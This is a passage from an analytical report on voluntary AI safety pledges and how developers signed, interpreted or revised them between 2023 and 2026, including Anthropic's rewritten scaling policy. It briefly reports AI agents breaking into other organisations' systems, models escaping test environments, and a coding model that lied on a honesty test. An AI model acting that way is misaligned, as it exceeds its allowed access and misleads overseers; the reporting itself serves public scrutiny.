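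Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that some companies had not received this request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The Commission had promised signatories roughly this treatment. Virkkunen did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether those that received no request had signed.

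The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. It chose companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions, whether or not they had joined the code.

Signing also gives a company little protection once something goes wrong. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI company. By November, the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), although both had signed every chapter of the code.

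Before enforcement began, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which had signed the whole code, did no better at disclosing their training data than xAI, which had signed a third of it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found in December 2025 that the first three had released new models with only brief descriptions of the training data, far short of the summary that the Act requires. Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that xAI had not published a proper summary either.

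Many summaries appeared around the time the AI Office gained its powers. AIAL found 39 by early August 2026 but thought another 20 were missing. It gave most of the summaries it assessed a C for transparency. OpenAI had published a summary for one version of GPT-5.6 but not for another. The prospect of fines seems to have influenced these companies more than having signed the code.

### A club with a regulator for an audience

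The forestalling explanation does not fit the AI code, because the Act was already law. A company could still hope for a delay, but signing would hardly have helped it get one. Signalling also fits poorly, because full signatories did no better on the training summaries. They should have done better if signatures separated careful firms from careless ones.

Some companies may have signed partly to prepare for enforcement, but every developer had to prepare, including those that refused. Only signatories get a recognised way to show compliance, with a promise of lighter supervision. These benefits are a club good because the Commission can withhold them from outsiders. The lighter supervision resembles the leniency that Innes and Sam found for members of the 33/50 Program, although the Commission announces it openly, whereas the American agency denied favouring members.

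Meta cannot free ride on Google's signature, and that signature may even leave Meta worse off. The AI Office has only 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, so the fewer companies it has to assess by a method other than the code, the more time it can spend on each.

xAI's partial signature is the best evidence that companies weigh the code chapter by chapter. A firm that wanted only a good name with the public would have had reason to sign all three, or to sign the easiest and say that it had "signed". Meta's acceptance of one code and refusal of another suggests the same kind of calculation. These are only two companies, though, and both have strong political opinions about European regulation. Nobody outside them knows what they thought each chapter would cost.

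The value of signing the code depends on how the AI Office treats companies that don't sign. If Meta meets the Act's requirements in its own way without much trouble, signatories will have taken on commitments for a benefit they could do without, and they can leave whenever they like. The same commitments will start to look like a small burden if the AI Office challenges Meta's alternative or fines the company.

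## Case evidence: AI pledges with no law behind them

Unlike the EU's codes, six AI pledges made between July 2023 and December 2026 have no statute behind them, so a company that refused one could carry on as before. Signing couldn't make compliance easier, because there was no law to comply with. Any gain from signing had to come from the company's reputation, the sponsor's goodwill or the pledge's effect on future law.

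### The 2023 commitments and how well companies kept them

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts, and to tell governments and each other what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. The other commitments covered outside reports of vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated content, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on social risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

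The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so no company had to re-examine what it was already selling. The White House set up no audits or penalties. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect. Congress has passed no such law, so the commitments should still apply, but the administration that secured them left office in January 2025, and its successor has focused on its own pledges.

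Outside researchers ended up doing the checking. In 2025, Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on it, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

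A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights, since companies earned credit only for what outsiders could see, and security teams have good reason to keep their methods private. But a company can describe its security in general terms without helping thieves, and most had not done so. Few customers or journalists ask how an AI company guards its servers, so a firm that signed for its reputation had little to gain from publishing such a description.

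The seven companies that signed first scored higher on average than those that joined later. In Climate Challenge, too, the electric utilities that joined early did more to cut emissions than the latecomers. The reason may be different here, because utilities chose when to join, whereas the White House decided which AI companies to approach first. It started mostly with leading developers of large models, which had safety teams and were used to publishing test results. Later members included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which mainly do other things. A rubric about advanced models would give the first seven higher scores even if every company were equally sincere.

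Wang and colleagues did not score comparable companies that had not signed, so their results cannot show whether signing improved any company's conduct. The results are, however, evidence against the idea that signing worked as a signal. One signatory scored 83 per cent and others scored well below the average of 52, so outsiders could learn very little about a company from the fact that it had signed.

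### Seoul and the use of a deadline

The British and South Korean governments sponsored the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Four more, including Nvidia, joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model that it could not keep below that level.

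None of the other five pledges contains a promise as strict as that last one. But each company sets its own threshold and can revise it later, and the sponsors appointed nobody to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had less to do than the rest because they had already published frameworks. Google released its framework only four days before the commitments were announced.

Other signatories had to write a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of that month, and xAI published a draft. Nobody could have fined them for being late, but the summit gave officials and reporters a date on which to count the missing frameworks, and that seems to have been enough for these four. Still, only about a dozen of the 20 signatories had published a framework by that spring. The deadline also applied only to writing a document,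 which is much easier than holding back a profitable model.

### Paying for electricity

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 is about money rather than safety. At the White House, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised to keep the cost of their data centres' electricity off household bills. They agreed to build, bring or buy the new power supply they needed, and to pay for grid upgrades and the capacity built for them, even if they never used that capacity.

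This is probably the most expensive of the six pledges, yet it attracted most of the companies with large data centres. They had a strong commercial reason to sign. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that data centres have provoked grassroots opposition from both parties' voters across America, and a company that cannot get permission to build loses far more than the price of a substation. Residents also cannot easily tell whose data centre raised their bills, so they may blame the whole industry. That makes the industry's reputation a commons, as with chemical plants.

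The White House created no auditor for this pledge, but it may be easier to enforce than the others. U.S. states regulate what households pay for power. A company that puts its promise into a contract with a utility, on terms approved by a state regulator, can no longer drop it at will. It is harder to judge how much the pledge added, because utilities and states were already demanding that large new customers pay more of their own costs.

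Anthropic was not among the original signatories. It had announced in February that it would cover any price increases its data centres caused for consumers, so cost cannot explain its absence. The absence may have more to do with President Trump's order, less than a week before the signing, that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products in a dispute over their military use. It is unclear whether the White House invited the company.

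### The accord that Zuckerberg drafted

Anthropic returned to the White House on 29 September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball calls the same document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, in both training and use, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator should assess it from outside. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that problems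 get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The White House sponsored the accord, but the idea reportedly came from Mark Zuckerberg. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, gives more detail, drawing on Gold's reporting and a separate Politico account. At the dinner, held for China's president, Xi Jinping, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and the idea came out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump, while Huang gathered support among the guests.

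Five sources told Politico that Zuckerberg was the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. The sources are all anonymous and Meta declined to comment, so the account could exaggerate Zuckerberg's part, but two news organisations separately arrived at much the same version.

A company that drafts a pledge can leave out whatever it would find hard to do. The accord sets no common limit on risk, and each company builds its own controls and hires its own auditor. Nothing in it prevents a company from publishing its models' weights, which Meta still does for some models. But an agreement that six rivals had to accept within about a week was bound to be undemanding, so these gaps don't prove that Zuckerberg wrote the text to suit Meta.

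The conversation with Johnson fits the forestalling explanation, because the Speaker has great influence over which bills the House votes on. Duball reports that Johnson said advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the House's earlier AI proposals. Yet the accord also includes a clause saying it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. That clause would reassure people who want legislation without committing anyone to support it.

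Reputation is at least as plausible a motive. Mascellino connects the wording about hacking with incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which their models got into other organisations' systems or went beyond their test environments. All three companies signed, but so did Google, Nvidia and xAI, for which Mascellino lists no comparable disclosure. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Three companies picked at random from these eight would all be signatories 36 per cent of the time, so the fact that all three disclosing companies signed is weak evidence by itself.

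### Dates, but no penalties

At first, the accord had no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball points out that he omitted the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Signatories therefore had little sign that anyone in government meant to pursue them if they broke their word.

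The administration set up a task force, which formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026), and in early December it agreed dates with the six companies. The companies are to form their internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. No date applies to the auditors' actual work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any models.

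LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says the consequences of missing one are unknown. After Seoul, a public date got several companies to publish on time, so most of the six will probably announce a team and an auditor. Whether the auditors find anything, and whether the public hears about it, depends on terms each company negotiates for itself.

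### Why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were at the lunch where the others agreed on the accord. Neither company appears to have explained publicly why it did not sign.

Amazon and Microsoft may have thought the accord was meant for other kinds of company. It concerns firms that train and deploy frontier models, and both are better known for selling access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their cloud services. But both also train their own models, and Nvidia signed even though it mainly makes chips. A simpler possibility is that a week was too short for a large company's lawyers to approve a promise about board committees. Bezos stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021, so he may not have been there to commit the company to anything. That would not explain why Microsoft didn't sign, since its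 chief executive attended.

Free riding could explain why Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. If the accord makes a law less likely, they benefit without hiring an auditor, and the signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic already cover many of the models they sell. But their absence also makes the accord less effective at preventing a law. Zuckerberg wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to", and in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments a pledge reduced demand for regulation most when every company took part. A firm that badly wanted to prevent a law would therefore have had a reason to sign, especially since signing required so little.

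### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the full text, which has parts for both governments and companies. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut down any model under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to work on clear internal responsibilities and independent oversight, and to share information about serious incidents.

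Under the declaration, developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already lets outsiders test its models might not have to change anything. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

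The Paris text differs most from the accord in the role it gives governments. Its signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. They agree that the world needs a clear and predictable regulatory framework, and the government signatories want the law to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage. Trump, by contrast, presented the accord as a way for companies to police themselves.

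Six countries and ten companies signed on the day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The best-known companies were Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and the others were Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch government's list from the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company, without explanation.

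Even the wording seems to have been unsettled. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both list verification among the areas where signatories want quick results, but the Canadian version does not. Companies that approve a text while governments are still editing it probably do not treat each phrase as a burdensome obligation.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are also missing from both lists. None of these companies appears to have published a reason.

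### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent pledge is the least demanding. In September 2026, King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, ran confidential talks over the following weeks and published ten principles on 4 December. Under these principles, companies should build AI that is safe, honest and transparent, that serves people and the environment, and that leaves humans accountable for what it does. They should also be prudent when developing the most advanced models and share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.

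The principles come with no audits, deadlines or sanctions, and the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. It is also unclear whether anyone signed them, and a company that only took part in the talks has not promised to follow them. The foundation says only that participants from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies contributed to their development. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) likewise says the guidelines were "developed with" companies. However, LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signatories.

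Such general principles give companies little guidance on what they would have to do, and accepting them reveals little about a company to outsiders. Participants did get a reception at Buckingham Palace and association with the king. These benefits are a kind of club good, since the foundation and the palace decide who is invited, but a careless company would gain as much from them as a careful one.

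### Who signed what

The table covers eight American developers and Mistral, Europe's best-known one. For the power pledge, it shows only the original signatories.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU AI code 2025 | Power pledge, March 2026 | Accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 | Dumfries, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contributed |
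| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Contributed |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Contributed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Contributed |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Contributed |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| xAI | No | Yes | One chapter | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Contributed |
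| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not named |

Some companies' absences are easy to explain. xAI had launched only days before the first companies signed in 2023. Nvidia sells chips to the owners of giant data centres but is not a main owner itself, so it had little to promise about household power bills. Mistral is French and had no obvious reason to attend a White House lunch for American executives.

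All eight American companies accepted the Seoul commitments, but only three signed the Paris text two and a half years later, even though it cites Seoul as part of its groundwork. In 2024 a company could treat a safety pledge as fairly routine. By late 2026 the American government had its own accord and had declined to sign the French one, so signing a pledge also placed a company in a dispute between governments.

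The accord and the Paris Call make the best comparison because they came close together in time and covered much of the same ground. Of the eight American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic signed both; Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord; Microsoft signed only the Paris Call; and Amazon signed neither. A general liking or dislike for pledges doesn't explain why five of the eight signed one but not the other.

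### Sponsor, cost, checks or political ties

Outside checks are the weakest explanation for these choices. Google agreed in Washington to hire an outside auditor, so it can hardly have stayed out of the Paris Call to avoid outside evaluation, which the Paris text requires only "where appropriate". Microsoft accepted independent evaluation in Paris, so the accord's auditor requirement is unlikely to have deterred it. Checks might explain the choices better if companies knew exactly how strict each kind would be, but neither text specifies this.

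Cost is no better at explaining companies' decisions on the safety pledges. An internal team, an auditor and a board committee cost very little for companies the size of Microsoft and Amazon, and both had signed the power pledge, which may cost them billions. Google and Meta could afford shutdown mechanisms as easily as OpenAI could. Cost may matter more to small developers, who would notice the expense of an outside audit, but none of them had to decide about the accord at that lunch.

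The sponsor's nationality is a more promising explanation, but an incomplete one. Four of the eight American companies signed the American pledge and not the French one. But Google and Meta do not avoid foreign sponsors in general. Google signed the EU's AI code in 2025 and contributed to the Dumfries principles, and Meta signed the EU's labelling code in July 2026. Microsoft and Amazon had signed two earlier White House pledges, one under each party.

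Political ties fit somewhat more of the evidence. Anthropic was missing from the power pledge when its relations with the administration had collapsed, and it signed the accord after they had improved enough for Amodei to attend. Zuckerberg's draft began in a conversation with the Speaker. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with Washington might also avoid a declaration that the American government would not sign, but see no risk in principles from a charity and a king. That would explain why Google and Nvidia contributed to the Dumfries principles but did not join the Paris Call.

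OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are serious exceptions, because they also depend on good relations with the American government, yet all three signed in Paris. Companies may also have been thinking about more than one set of politicians. Gold's *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (2026) describes industry leaders being warmly welcomed at the White House while preparing for a Democratic Congress. Such a company could use the accord to please the president and then show it to his opponents as proof that it takes safety seriously.

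Another possible explanation is that companies chose between the two pledges based on what each implied about regulation. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI accepted the pledge that left companies in charge of their own controls but stayed out of the Paris Call, which endorsed government oversight. Firms that wanted to forestall a law would behave this way. OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed both, have each published proposals for regulating AI. But Google also signed the full EU code, which shows that it will work with regulators when a law already exists. And because the American government stayed out of the Paris Call too, the four companies' absence could also reflect a wish to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

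Meta's choices are hard to explain. It refused the AI code that independent experts had written for the EU, signed a labelling code close to its existing practice, drafted the accord, and stayed out of the Paris Call. All four decisions could reflect a preference for terms Meta has written or already meets. They could also reflect a dislike of European oversight of its models, but no objection to labelling pictures. Meta has given detailed reasons only for its decisions on the two European codes.

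About ten companies and their public statements can support comparisons like these, but they cannot prove why any company signed. Four explanations, each of which may or may not apply to a given company, allow 16 combinations for only nine developers in the table, so some combination will always fit. The problem is worse because Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta have not explained the decisions that would reveal most, and outsiders have to guess at the reasons.

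Later signatures could help explain why some companies have not signed. The Paris Call remains open to new endorsements. If the American government joined and Google and Nvidia quickly followed, political ties would look like the main obstacle, but if the two companies still refused, their objection would seem to be to the text itself. If Microsoft or Amazon joined the accord after its first deadlines had passed and the other companies' auditors had started work, that would suggest they had been waiting to see what it required.

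## Company documents: how AI firms revise or abandon commitments

Departures can help show why companies joined a pledge. But technology companies rarely leave as openly as Twitter left the EU's disinformation code, and AI developers seldom need to leave. Under the Seoul commitments, each developer wrote its own safety policy and can rewrite it while remaining a signatory. In July 2026, five months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic still listed Seoul among the pledges it was working to meet. The best evidence that a company has backed away from a commitment is therefore usually a change in its own documents.

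### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into safety levels, with more capable models needing better protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it could build a model before it had the matching safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

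Anthropic allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but not for ordinary competition. In a footnote, it refused to treat a dangerous model as acceptable just because rivals' models were dangerous too, since doing so could lead to a "race to the bottom".

Later versions gave rivals' behaviour a much larger role:

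| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals' behaviour matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Do not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic will delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals are careful |

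The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote contained an exception. Readers could easily have thought the commitment was firmer than it was.

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it turned a requirement for some of its future models, security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing them, into a recommendation for the industry. In return, it promised regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals, with public updates on its progress.

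Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and not all of the changes loosened it. One revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires Anthropic to show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could see them.

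### When Anthropic would still wait

An appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains when the company would delay a model because of its competitors' actions. It covers only "highly capable" models, such as one that could do the work of all Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, until it loses that lead or can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the catastrophic risks, it will also delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

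These promises do not require a delay in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. Even if all competitors were careful, Anthropic might not know it. Suppose there are five competitors, and Anthropic has an 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each one's safeguards. If these chances are independent, its chance of getting such evidence about all five is only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

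Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, is also doubtful about the appendix. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he describes it as a way to signal intentions rather than a robust solution to the coordination problem. A later revision added that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Anthropic explained that it had always been free to do this, so outsiders gained no new promise to hold it to.

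### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. First, its tests could no longer show that a model was clearly safe but could not show that it was dangerous either, so reaching a threshold did little to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND, a research institute, had described its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

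Karnofsky weighs these reasons differently. He writes that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, potentially for years. Staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think their judgements were unreasonable, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

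The timing suggests that cost mattered. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already introduced at what it called reasonable cost, and dropped a promise that was about to become very expensive. It had made smaller changes at similar moments. In 2023, it promised to define its fourth safety level before training models that needed the third. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it activated the third level's safeguards. In May 2025, when it activated those safeguards, it also stopped requiring them to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question did not depend much on such theft. That may be right, but the change also let Anthropic activate the safeguards without meeting that requirement.

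These documents can rule out some explanations. Karnofsky began arguing for the rewrite in February 2025, so events in early 2026 cannot have given him the idea. But the documents cannot show what persuaded the rest of the company a year later. The reasons Anthropic published could all be true, and the company could also have wanted to avoid losing money.

### Objections and replies

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They say that breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention, and that admitting in a report that the risks are high will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and they think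 Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes no company can solve the problem alone.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firm promise. But he doubts that any leading AI company would pause for long under such a policy, and he would rather say so in advance. Critics asked why Anthropic did not keep the promise until it needed the exception. He replies that using the exception at the last moment would have taught other companies that they could scrap a promise once it became inconvenient, without causing any public alarm.

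Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. This is a reasonable defence of the rewrite, but it also means the original promise was weak evidence of what Anthropic would do.

Karnofsky says the old policy did change some of Anthropic's conduct. He believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons without something like it. The work needed many busy teams to cooperate, and a public goal gave them a reason to. He thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews can motivate staff even without the threat of a pause, but admits it is an open question whether the new goals will work as well.

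### The safety index and other companies

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, published a safety index covering nine companies. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed promises to pause development near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The seven outside reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

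Anthropic still came first, with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. When outsiders compare companies, the leader can weaken its promises and still rank first, as long as its rivals do the same.

Several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, so a more optimistic panel might have given higher grades. Mistral, which received a failing grade, complained that the method penalises open models. Readers can, however, check changes in the wording of company documents without relying on the grades. In February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta's 2025 framework called for it to stop developing a model if it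 could not reduce the model's critical risks. Axios does not say what Meta later changed, and it quotes a response from only one company, Mistral.

A company can also keep its wording and interpret it narrowly. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three examples collected by the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies:

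| Company | What its framework required | What it did | Its defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cybersecurity ability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex with measures that it admitted might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods |
| Google | New tests after a material increase in performance | Released an improved Deep Think mode and pointed to tests of an earlier model | The earlier tests applied, and it had run additional ones |
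| xAI | No release of a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test | Released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, a week after publishing the rule | The limit did not apply to a coding model |

xAI's case is the clearest because its rule contained a number. The others turn on what the wording meant, and the companies that wrote it also interpreted it.

### Why promises become conditional

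A pause hurts a company more when rivals are close behind. A company with a one-year lead can pause for six months and stay ahead, but a company with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. A pause also costs a company more as its value grows. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made its promise, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A pause that reduced the company's value by a tenth would have cost $400 million in 2023 and $175 billion in 2026.

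Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause. The table shows the value of each outcome to one of them, counting both profit and the risk of a disaster.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 7 | −3 |
| Company continues | 9 | 4 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and get 4, although they would each get 7 by pausing together. A company that promised to pause regardless would get −3, because its rival would continue. If they are instead offered an agreement that takes effect only if both sign, a company can't get 9 by refusing, because its rival will not pause alone. Each company gets 4 by refusing and 7 by signing, so both sign.

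An agreement to pause works only if both companies fear the risk and can check that the other has paused. A rival that sees no danger might value both companies continuing at 10 and both pausing at 8, so it would refuse to sign. Karnofsky thinks some real companies are like this. The game in the table is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, but he rejects that comparison because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as a chance to catch up.

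On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

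Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For *N* words to which the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

(1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*), with *n* = *N*.

If a model gives one word a probability of a half and the next an eighth, its perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. A model that gave four words equal probability at each step would have the same perplexity. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

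Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This can make a model much better at writing software but no better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

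The exchange shows that both companies are willing to discuss a shared limit in public. It is weak evidence that either would accept one, because proposing a limit commits a company to very little until rivals agree to it. Competition law could also be an obstacle, since the companies would be agreeing to restrict their own products.

### What breaking a promise can cost

Customers have little reason to punish a company for dropping a promise to pause. A business that uses Claude to write software benefits from each new model, and a pause would delay the next one. Judging by Anthropic's stock market value, investors do not seem to have punished it severely either, although they may have disliked the change and bought the shares for other reasons. Employees may care more, especially those who joined because of the company's reputation for safety, and employees are expensive to replace.

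Companies that break their commitments may also be penalized under American law on deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. Facebook paid no fine in 2012 when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

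Such a case would be harder to bring over an AI safety policy. Anthropic published its new terms openly, so later customers could see that it had dropped the promise. xAI released a model that exceeded a limit it had just published, which looks more like a broken promise, but the commission would still have to show that the limit mattered to people choosing a coding model. The commission does not appear to have brought a case of this kind.

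California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner. Breaking the voluntary policy therefore does not in itself violate the law's requirement to follow a published framework.

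Statements to investors carry more legal risk. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them. A company therefore has good reason to promise investors only as much safety as it is sure it can deliver, but it can also get into trouble by saying too little about the dangers. The State of AI, a commentary site, says that if Anthropic used the language of its safety staff, it would give hostile lawyers a damaging admission, and if it played down the risk, those staff would be publicly contradicting the company.

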